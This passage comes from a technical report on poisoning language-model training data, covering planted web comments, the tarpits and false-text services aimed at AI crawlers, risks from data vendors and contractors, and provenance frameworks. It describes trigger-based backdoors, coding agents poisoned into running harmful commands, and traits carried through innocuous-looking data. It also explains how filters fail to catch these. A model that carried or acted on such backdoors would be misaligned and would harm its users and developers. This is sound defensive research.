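| Harmful answer with a trigger | Trigger remains | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish remain | 1.2% |
| Repetition of an earlier instruction | Repetition remains | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed most of the triggers and nearly all the strange text, so it might offer some protection against backdoors that depend on an exact phrase. It offers much less protection against false claims. Even in the second row of the table, where the trigger usually disappeared, the harmful content remained in 70% of documents. Rewriting may also raise a page's score in a later filter, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style text gets higher scores. Neither study tested the two effects together.

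### Effects on trained models

A planted comment may reach the corpus without changing the model. Graf and colleagues tested this effect separately by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on passages that praised one company over a rival. The three pairs of rivals were carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine makers. For each pair, the researchers kept 20 questions and answers out of training and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

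The models then went through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests as a chat assistant, on data that contained no planted text. The table shows the results when planted passages made up 0.1% of the original training tokens and were laid out like a chat transcript. Increases are in percentage points over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Increase before tuning | Increase after tuning | Share of effect left |
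|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Tuning removed more of the effect in the two largest models. This is encouraging, but the decline isn't steady, and with so few test questions, changes of two or three points could easily be noise. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for commercial ones. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors from the original training persisted through later fine-tuning, so tuning that weakens a preference between two companies may not remove a backdoor.

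At the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, the effect before tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted passages, about 20 times as many for the 1.3-billion-parameter model as for the smallest. That may explain the growth, although larger models might also learn more from each passage.

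The format of the text mattered too. Plain questions and answers with no labels look more like ordinary comments and would be harder to filter out. Before tuning, they worked almost as well as the chat transcripts. After tuning, their effect in the two largest models was close to zero (+0.1 and −0.3 points).

#### How many comments the tested doses would need

The doses in these experiments are much larger than 250 comments. Olmo 3's main mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, so a dose of 0.001% is about 59 million tokens. At about 50 tokens per planted comment, that would take 1.2 million surviving comments. With a 4% survival rate, an attacker would have to post about 30 million comments on pages with comment sections, or fewer if the model trained on some of those pages more than once.

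If the number of exposures matters more than their share of the data, the attack would require fewer comments. The largest model was trained on about 10,000 planted passages at the lowest dose, which corresponds to roughly 250,000 posted comments. The experiments can't show which estimate is closer, because larger models were also trained on more planted passages. The researchers also mixed the passages directly into the training data. They did not train a model on pages whose comments had passed through the whole pipeline, where each comment would appear below an article on another subject.

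### Remedies for user-submitted text

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to data pipelines but tested none of them. The first is comment-aware extraction, in which software identifies comments and either removes them or filters them separately from the article. Some of the tools already exist. Resiliparse, the text extractor used for Dolma 3, has an option to treat comment sections as main content. Trafilatura's *Core functions* describes a setting that includes comments by default but can be turned off. Repeating the HalfLife analysis with comments explicitly excluded would show how far the 71.9% extraction rate falls. Websites mark up comments in many ways, so some would probably get through.

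Removing every comment would also lose good text. On a forum, the replies are the main reason to read the page, and some of DCLM's examples of good text came from Reddit posts. Filtering comments separately could keep useful answers, and a bad comment would no longer benefit from the article's score. But a classifier that favors fluent explanations could still pass one that is false.

Under provenance-aware filtering, developers would flag or down-weight pages that accept posts without an account. If 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those have open forms, the rule would affect less than 1% of crawled pages, so the loss to the corpus looks fairly small. But it would penalise legitimate small sites, and an attacker who can register accounts automatically could post on sites that require them.

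The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag new user-submitted text. If the apple-tree article has three comments in March and forty in June, a developer could remove the newer ones or use the March copy. A burst of similar comments across many sites would be even more suspicious. However, this method would also flag most honest comments when they first appear, and Common Crawl may have only one copy of a page. Olmo 3's deduplication makes the comparison harder because it keeps the most recent near-copy, which is likely to contain the most comments.

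Website owners could also require accounts, limit how quickly people can post, or use software that flags repetitive comments. Because so many of the affected pages run on WordPress, better defaults there could protect many corpora. These changes would not remove comments that Common Crawl has already stored, and developers still train on archives that are many years old.

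## Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and websites that feed false text to AI crawlers

Website owners can send a crawler any text they like, without having to get past the spam filters and moderators that screen comments planted on other people's sites. Owners who want to mislead or obstruct AI crawlers mainly use cloaking, tarpits and services that supply false text, and some combine these methods.

Cloaking means serving a crawler a different page from the one a human visitor gets at the same URL. The server can recognise a crawler by its IP address or by the name it sends with each request, such as Common Crawl's "CCBot". If the owner of the apple-tree site sent CCBot an article with the wrong pruning season, human readers would still see the correct season and have no error to report.

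Nepenthes, a tarpit that a programmer known as Aaron B released in January 2025, serves crawlers an endless series of slow-loading pages that link only to more such pages. Their text comes from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample text, so short phrases make sense but whole sentences usually don't. The documentation for a similar program, *iocaine 2.0.0*, describes a setup that serves generated pages to AI crawlers and the real site to everyone else, which is also a form of cloaking.

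Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies text and code that look normal but contain errors. Website owners set up their servers to pass this material to crawlers, so one developer can improve the output for many sites at once.

Another tactic is to post false claims on an open forum, where everyone can see them. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a Reddit group that invented a story about US Vice President J.D. Vance dying of rabies. DuckDuckGo's AI search then told users that Vance and President Trump had died of it. The false claim came through live search, and there is no evidence that it entered any model's training data.

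### Aims and objections

Cloudflare has the mildest aims with AI Labyrinth, a tarpit it offers its customers. According to its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, and blocking them only prompted their operators to change tactics. The labyrinth wastes the crawlers' resources and helps identify them, since a visitor who follows four links into a maze of irrelevant pages is almost certainly a program. Cloudflare fills the maze with accurate scientific text to avoid spreading misinformation, and doesn't show the links to verified crawlers. It still offered the tool in August 2026, and its documentation page, *AI Labyrinth*, says that bots that respect no-crawl instructions will ignore the links.

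Aaron B wanted to give robots.txt "teeth" after Facebook's crawler hit the programmer's site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. The project's website, quoted in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, suggests that site owners can use Nepenthes to hide real pages among many fake ones, or to waste AI companies' computing power and fill their disks with nonsense.

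*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Poison Fountain's developers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. They think regulation alone can't work because the technology is already too widespread.

Critics disagree about whether these tools are useless or dangerous. Someone claiming to run an AI company said that tarpits were easy to avoid, and Aaron B replied by pointing to several million lines of access logs. The logs are good evidence that crawlers enter tarpits, but they don't show that anyone trained a model on the text the crawlers collected. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoning could harm hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often use narrower datasets and undergo fewer security checks.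 In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

### What Common Crawl collected

Zhang and colleagues, at the CISPA cybersecurity research centre in Germany, published the most detailed study of these tools in November 2026. Of the 931,640 Reddit posts they started with, 3,312 discussed some action against AI, and 151 of those concerned data poisoning. Users disagreed about whether the tools worked. In 11 of the 43 threads with testable claims about the output, users said it would pass developers' filters, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

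From the posts, the researchers found eight public addresses serving generated text. They searched for them in Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026, downloaded every archived page and checked that it contained the tool's output. Common Crawl had captured three of the eight.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
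| Tarpit on a blogger's site | 179 | 55 |
| **Total** | **704** | **564** |

The blogger's tarpit served the same small set of pages at many addresses, so deduplication would remove most of its captures. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so its 14 captures were all different.

At about three billion pages per crawl, 564 documents are roughly one page in 30 million. The true number is higher because Common Crawl also held 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Zhang and colleagues excluded these because the two sites did not appear in the Reddit posts.

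The tools' developers ran all three captured sources. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight didn't appear in Common Crawl, so the study doesn't show that recruiting other website owners has put any false text into the archive. A tool meant to punish crawlers that break the rules also caught Common Crawl, which follows them and hadn't ignored any site's instructions. The Nepenthes site's robots.txt excluded only its download directories, and Poison Fountain returned generated text even when a crawler requested robots.txt.

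#### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also looked for output from the Nepenthes maze in FineWeb, which uses crawls up to June 2025. Common Crawl had captured 53 of the maze's pages by then, and the two crawls the researchers searched held 36 of them. They found one maze page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

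One page is about what would be expected from the researchers' tests. When they ran archived maze pages through a copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived, which would be 1.1 pages out of 36.

### Errors in the text and code

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, about half text and half code. Three researchers read a sample of 322 and looked for functions that don't exist, misuse of real functions, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. One program wrote an empty value whenever it had data to save. A baseball report named a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros.

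The three readers agreed closely, but they did not check a matching sample of ordinary code. Programs on GitHub contain bugs too, so we can't tell from the 66.5% how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

The check was hard to automate. Six language models received the same instructions as the human readers, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which require reading the whole document to detect. The newest models might do better, but running them on billions of documents would cost far more than using a small classifier.

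### How much passed the filters

A copy of the filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, an open family of code models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code samples, compared with 95.0% of raw GitHub files. The pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. None of these stages runs the program or checks its logic, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid. Filtering therefore barely changed the share of defective samples, which fell from 66.5% to 65.2%.

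The code in StarCoder2's training data comes from public repositories, not web crawls, so this result applies only if somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to a site like GitHub. A tool called Slopinator automates the uploading, but the study didn't measure how much of this code is already on such sites.

The results for text varied much more. The table shows the share of documents that passed copies of three web-text pipelines.

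| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Among raw web pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's text did much worse than these English pages in FineWeb and slightly better in C4. It seems to do better than the real web in the first two columns partly because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English and the pipelines drop the rest.

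#### Why format decided the result

One rule, which requires most of the words on a page to contain at least one letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. Most of that text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The same rule removed genuine documentation even more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitation documentation and 0.3% of the genuine documentation.

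The overall figure of 13.0% therefore combines styles with very different rates. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 were technical documentation and most of the others were news. If that sample is typical, roughly two-thirds of the text in other styles got through. Errors in the texts didn't help the filters catch them either. Of the 27 audited texts that FineWeb's pipeline kept, 23 were defective.

The tarpits also failed because of their format. Iocaine's pages have links and titles but no article, and FineWeb's extraction software found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000. The text from the blogger's tarpit was also Markov output, but 69.1% of its pages passed FineWeb's pipeline. To see why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's page layout with their own generated text, and 91.9% of the pages passed. When they left out the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed, as expected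 from FineWeb's rule about lines that end in punctuation. Raising the number of links on each page from 5 to 60 made no difference in FineWeb, where the extractor discards lists of links, but it cut the share of pages that survived in C4 from 49.2% to 28.6%.

DCLM's quality classifier, which gives higher scores to explanatory text, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Earlier rules in the full DCLM pipeline still removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text. But the full pipeline also rejected 98.8% of pages already in FineWeb, so its removal of Poison Fountain's text is not evidence that it can detect false content.

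#### Three published attacks

Poison Fountain's output may not harm a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested data from three attacks that earlier researchers had shown to work. One plants a rare trigger word in film reviews, another teaches a code assistant to suggest insecure code, and the third makes a chatbot give harmful answers when a trigger appears. Each poisoned document had a clean original for comparison.

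| Attack | Difference in survival, poisoned minus clean |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0 points |
| Code suggestions | −3.3 to 0.0 points |
| Harmful chatbot answers | −5.9 to +6.4 points |

The ranges cover different pipelines and, for code, variants of the attack. The filters sometimes passed poisoned documents more often than clean ones, because the attack replaced short refusals with longer, more fluent answers.

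These results support the view that the filters don't respond to poison as such. However, the test is somewhat artificial, because the first and third attacks use labelled reviews and ratings of chatbot answers, which developers wouldn't normally put through a web-text pipeline.

### Effects on models remain unknown

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the output they collected, so their study does not show whether Poison Fountain makes a model worse at programming or how many documents that would take. The four pipelines were also public, not those of commercial developers.

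A backdoor depends on many documents that pair the same trigger with the same response, so Poison Fountain's 14 captured documents shouldn't be compared with the 250 that can plant one. In Poison Fountain's 2,000 responses, every defect that the readers confirmed appeared exactly once. Training on many unrelated mistakes is closer to training on careless writing than to learning a hidden instruction, and correct text might dilute them. Serious damage from small amounts is therefore less likely, although only a training experiment could settle the question.

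The same variety makes the output hard to trace. Searching other datasets for a distinctive false phrase finds nothing, because the service never repeats one. The phrases that do recur are ordinary ones it copied from real sources.

### Checks that a crawler can make

The simplest defence against a tarpit is to limit the number of pages crawled per site. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler ran out of addresses on the ordinary site after 395 requests, but on Iocaine it still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Common Crawl already caps the number of addresses it samples from each domain. This limits the waste, but the crawl still took in 495 pages of Nepenthes.

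To detect cloaking, a crawler can fetch the same page twice, once under its own name and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the copies. Researchers used this method against search-engine spam two decades ago. But real pages also change between visits as headlines and adverts rotate. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) found that a simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites even when both requests came from the same browser, nearly as many as when one came from an AI crawler.

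Their solution is to fetch the page as a browser at least twice and subtract the normal variation. Let d be the difference between two copies, from 0 for the same wording to 1 for no shared five-word sequences. If B₁ and B₂ are the browser's copies and C is the crawler's, the score is:

min(d(B₁, C), d(B₂, C)) − d(B₁, B₂)

If the browser's two copies differ by 0.10 and the crawler's copy differs from the closer one by 0.40, the score is 0.30, well above the threshold of 0.05 used for most of the study. A separate count of added words catches short insertions. With both tests, false alarms fell to 0.9% of sites, and the method found 97% of the changes the researchers planted on test pages.

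In October 2026, Chen and colleagues applied it to 4,705 popular sites. When they used CCBot's name, 25.3% of the sites refused the request and 3.9% sent altered content. Most of the alterations were unrelated to AI, since 2.9% of sites also altered pages for a made-up bot. Only four sites sent AI crawlers text that was addressed to AI systems and absent from the pages sent to browsers. One was a major news publisher whose pages for AI crawlers included a bank's sponsored copy. None of the four was serving decoys, but the search focused on instructions, advertising and text that mentioned AI, so a plausible fake article might have been mistaken for an ordinary difference between versions.

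The method also misses sites that check a crawler's network address, because the researchers couldn't send requests from an AI company's addresses. They could only use Anthropic's fetching tool to retrieve 326 pages. A company that runs a crawler could do the full comparison.

There is little sign that anyone checks training data by comparing the page a crawler receives with the page a browser receives. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search tools make this comparison and flag any text that appears only in the tool's copy, but they don't report any tools that do. The published accounts of Olmo 3 and FineWeb don't appear to describe it either, and commercial developers reveal too little about their crawlers for outsiders to know whether they do it.

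Cost is one likely reason, because three requests per page would turn a crawl of three billion pages into nine billion requests, although a developer could check a sample. A crawler would also have to pretend to be a browser, which many site owners would regard as evasion. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 61% of the refusals AI crawlers met on one network disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome.

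Comparing the text served to a crawler with the text served to a browser would not have caught the Nepenthes and Poison Fountain pages in Common Crawl, because those sources were open to everyone and would have sent a browser generated text too. Fetching the same address twice within a minute, with the same user agent, might make Poison Fountain easier to spot, since ordinary articles rarely change completely in that time.

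Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also watch for addresses that the tools' users disclose, and block those addresses. Developers could do this without judging the text itself. It would have blocked all 564 documents in the paper's main count, but not the 4,353 from Iocaine's developer, whose sites nobody had mentioned in the posts.

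## Data bought from vendors and written by contractors

Developers can buy data instead of depending on the open web. A purchased dataset comes from a named supplier under a contract, and strangers can't normally add to it the way they can comment on a web page. But the supplier may have hired thousands of contractors to write it, and the buyer usually has to trust what the supplier says about who they were.

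### What developers buy

Some purchases are licensed archives, such as a newspaper's back issues. The text already exists, so the main provenance questions are whether the seller has the right to sell it and whether anyone has changed it.

Vendors produce other data to order. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). One expert might write a good answer to a question about drug interactions, while another contractor might pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use many such preference ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to get higher scores.

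Vendors also sell training environments, which are simulated tasks that are marked automatically. For a coding model, an environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that determine whether the model's repair earns a reward. Vendors and developers also use AI models to generate questions, answers and records of completed tasks.

The work often passes through several parties. Scale AI, a large annotation company, used independent contractors who signed up through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Clients can be as hard to identify as workers. Tech Policy Press describes a 2024 project that asked people in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico to sell photos of children. Appen, another large vendor, did not answer questions about the purpose of such projects or their clients.

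### Why a small set can matter more per document

A million tokens of worked chemistry problems bought from a vendor would make up 0.000017% of Olmo 3's main mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. They would make up 0.001% of the 100-billion-token midtraining phase, a share about 59 times as large. Fine-tuning sets can be much smaller still, with only a few thousand examples.

Share is only part of the explanation, since backdoors seem to depend more on the number of poisoned documents. Data used late in training also teaches a model directly how to respond to requests, and less training follows that could weaken its effect. A preference rating can have a wide effect because the reward model generalises from it. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers, the reward model will favour such answers on questions no rater saw. A faulty test in a training environment can also reward the same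 bad shortcut thousands of times.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples of instructions and answers were enough to let an attacker manipulate a model's predictions with a trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning at this stage of training and poisoning of the original training data the two main threats to a model's integrity.

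Buying clean data doesn't necessarily undo the effects of a poisoned corpus. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that learned a backdoor from poisoned documents and kept it through a full set of later training stages, which were modelled on Olmo 3's and used clean data.

### Incidents at Scale AI and Mercor

#### Spam and bought accounts

In 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that supplied training data to Google. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager said that nobody checked whether workers had the degrees that clients required. Some of the workers Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which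 hides a computer's location. Scale said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivering anything to customers.

The documents are good evidence that contractors submitted bad data, but not that any of it reached Google's models. Nothing suggests that anyone altered finished files, so checking hashes would not have caught the spam.

Workers can also hide who they are by buying someone else's account. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter with a Spanish phone number joined a messaging group run by someone who claimed to have verified Outlier accounts. A person with a Kenyan number soon asked for help setting up an account in Spain. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to such accounts, although the main platforms ban resale. Most buyers probably just want the work. No one is known to have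 used a bought account to plant a backdoor, but a saboteur could use one to work under another person's name.

#### Exposed project files

Also in 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents containing instructions, training data and other project material. Some were editable, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

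The exposure of Scale's Google Docs is well documented, but no outsider is known to have altered them. Alteration was possible, and the instructions may have been a more useful target than the data. Changing one line about which answers to prefer would have led honest contractors to produce biased ratings. Google Docs keeps a history of edits, so Scale should have been able to check for tampering.

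#### The Mercor breach

The Mercor breach of 2026 began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. The code was designed to steal passwords and other credentials, and developers removed it within hours. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, said it had taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors.

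The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets "may have been compromised", which could mean copied or altered. The published evidence concerns copying, and there is no known case of training data being altered.

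That doesn't prove the data is intact. Stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder edit files as well as read them. A customer who downloaded a dataset before the breach could compare its hashes with those of Mercor's current copy, but work that contractors wrote afterwards would have no earlier version to compare. The theft could also help a later attacker, since someone who has read a project's instructions and examples can write poisoned items that look like the rest.

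Mercor also faces lawsuits over the origin of its data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises a claim that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims. In late 2026, the company was planning an office in Asia and hoped to sign Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If a vendor sells the same material to several competing developers, an undetected change to that material could affect all of them.

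### Microsoft's research on coding agents

A coding agent is a model that reads files, edits programs and runs commands on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and models can make such agents run an attacker's code.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give detailed results from what is probably the same research, since the two publications share three authors. They fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 records of an agent solving coding tasks. They added poisoned records, in which a trigger in a file or tool output led the agent to run a harmful command, and an equal number of matching clean records without the trigger. They tested the models on five open-source projects that were not in the training data.

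| Poisoned records per 100 original records | Approximate number of poisoned records | Attack success on new projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | up to 240 | 0% |
| 25 | 600 | 33–63% |
| 50 | 1,200 | 84–95% |

The ranges cover both models and three harmful commands, but the researchers tested the lowest doses with only one command. These doses are much higher than in the earlier experiments with chat models. With the extra clean records included, the 1,200 poisoned records made up a quarter of the final training set. Syros and colleagues found that the attack almost never worked on new projects unless the written reasoning in the poisoned records openly acknowledged the trigger. A buyer who read a few dozen records would probably notice this reasoning. The paper cites other work in which models learned to hide such reasoning, so future attacks may be harder to spot.

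Testing the finished model was less useful than reading the data would have been. The smaller model's score on one coding benchmark fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning. After a short round of further training on ordinary tasks, the score rose to 35.6%, but the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The models almost never ran the harmful command without the trigger. In another experiment, the researchers tied the backdoor to a tool found in only one agent program. It never fired when they ran the model in a different program, so a buyer who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong.

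The attacker in these experiments has more power than a typical vendor, because they choose the training method as well as the data and then publish the finished model. The results show what a hostile model supplier could do, but not that a contractor could get the same effect by slipping records into a dataset that someone else filters and trains on.

### Subliminal learning and the identity of the generating model

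Reading the data may not help at all if an AI model wrote it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that has no visible connection to the trait.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the new model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful traits also passed through numbers, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

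The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A base model is the set of internal numbers, or parameters, from which later training starts. The mathematics suggests why this matters. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. On any input, the teacher's output then shifts by roughly JΔ, where J describes how sensitive the output is to each parameter. A student that takes a small step towards the teacher's output changes its own parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's, one multiplies the two directions together:

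Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction, whatever the subject of the data. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the guarantee doesn't hold. The argument covers only one small step, but the experiments suggest the effect can last through ordinary fine-tuning.

Provenance records for generated data therefore need to name the exact model that produced it, including its base model and any later training. A brand name isn't enough, because models of different sizes in the same family may have different starting parameters. The risk of passing on hidden traits is probably greatest in a developer's own pipeline, where one version of a model often writes training data for the next. The ChatGPT text that Scale's contractors submitted for Google would be unlikely to pass on such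 traits, because OpenAI's and Google's models have different bases, but it could still teach Google's models any errors it contained.

The owl experiment used data from a single teacher, whereas a commercial training set mixes many sources, which may weaken the effect.

### Checks on suppliers

Contracts can require a vendor to name its subcontractors, report breaches and disclose any use of AI. Some proposals would turn such terms into legal duties. Large buyers can insist on these terms because vendors may depend on their business. Tech Policy Press cites a data-work firm that earned 48% of its profits from a single technology company. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, in which buyers confirm that vendors have adequate security. But a contract doesn't detect anything by itself, and Sherman points out that access controls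 and encryption don't solve data poisoning.

Identity checks usually link a worker's account to a phone number, an address, an identity document and a tax number. Because accounts are bought and sold, checking only at registration can't confirm who does the work later. Repeated checks during the work would make a bought account less useful, but would also be more intrusive. Verifying a worker's identity does little to establish whether they are competent or honest.

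**Planted test items** are questions whose answers the vendor already knows. They work well against careless workers, since someone guessing among four options has about a 0.1% chance of getting five test items right (0.25⁵). But a saboteur can answer nearly everything correctly and spoil only the items on one subject, which the tests may never cover.

**Overlapping annotation** assigns the same item to several workers and keeps the majority answer. If 10% of workers are hostile and the vendor assigns three at random, the chance that at least two are hostile is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. This calculation assumes the three are independent. One person with several bought accounts can outvote an honest worker, and three workers who paste in the same chatbot's answer will agree even when it is wrong. The method suits ratings better than essays or computer programs, because two experts rarely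 write the same thing.

**Quarantine** means keeping a new delivery out of training until someone has hashed and inspected it. If a quarter of the records were poisoned, as in the Microsoft experiments, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include a poisoned one. If only one record in a thousand were poisoned, the inspector would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it. Quarantine also gives the buyer time to learn of problems at the vendor. A Mercor customer who received data in March 2026 and held it until mid-April would have heard about the breach before using it.

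**Chain-of-custody records** list who wrote each item, under which version of the instructions, who reviewed it and which AI model, if any, took part. If files are hashed at every handover, the records can also show at which stage a file changed. If a worker turns out to be a spammer, the buyer can remove only the items from that account. Even a signed record can be wrong, since a contractor who secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer will be listed as its author.

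## SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore applied to datasets

Like data vendors, software companies face the problem of showing where a file came from. In 2020, attackers slipped malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and its customers installed them. According to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), that attack led to Sigstore, a project that makes it easier to sign software. Sigstore works alongside in-toto, a format for signed statements about each step in making a file, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scale for how far to trust such statements.

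### How the frameworks work in software

A build system turns a program's source code into the file that users install. Even if the source code is clean, a user can't easily tell whether the installed file came from it.

With **in-toto**, whoever carries out a step signs a record of it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the current format, in which a statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. The subjects are files, identified by their hashes. The predicate is a claim about those files, for example that a certain program produced them from certain inputs, and software uses the predicate type to interpret it. Someone with the statements for every step can check that the expected steps produced a file.

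**SLSA** grades the evidence about a build. The levels below come from SLSA's *Build* page for version 1.2, the current one.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the file was built, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

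Anyone can forge an L1 record. Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. Forging an L3 record requires exploiting a flaw in the platform, which most attackers couldn't do.

Sigstore spares developers from guarding a private key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google one, and creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The developer signs the file's hash, sends the signature and certificate to a public log, and no longer needs the private key. Nobody can delete a log entry without being detected. The log also records when the signature was made, so users can check years later that the certificate was valid at that time.

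If a thief signs a file with a stolen account, the log makes the signature visible but doesn't prevent it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this visibility as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. This protection works only if someone at the company watches the log for unexpected entries. The log also doesn't record which site distributed a file, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out.

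### What counts as source and build for a dataset

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training a model to building a program, with the training data as a dependency (a component that comes from elsewhere). The comparison also applies to making the corpus, which is itself a build.

| Software | Making a corpus | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Filtering code and settings | Training code and settings |
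| Dependencies | Crawl archives, blocklists, quality classifiers | The finished corpus |
| Build | Extraction, filtering, deduplication | Training |
| Builder | The computers that run the pipeline | The training cluster |
| Finished file | The corpus | The model |

The crawl archive has more in common with a dependency than with source, because the developer didn't write its text and can't review most of it. One could still treat it as source, since the corpus consists of that text.

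SLSA has no track for datasets. The closest match is the Dependency track, described in the working draft *Tracks*, which covers third-party software. Its first level requires an inventory of the software brought in. The second requires identity checks and a signed record each time software is brought in, and the third blocks software that arrives any other way. A data team could apply the same rules to crawl archives and vendors' deliveries, although the draft doesn't mention this use.

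### A signed chain from crawl to training

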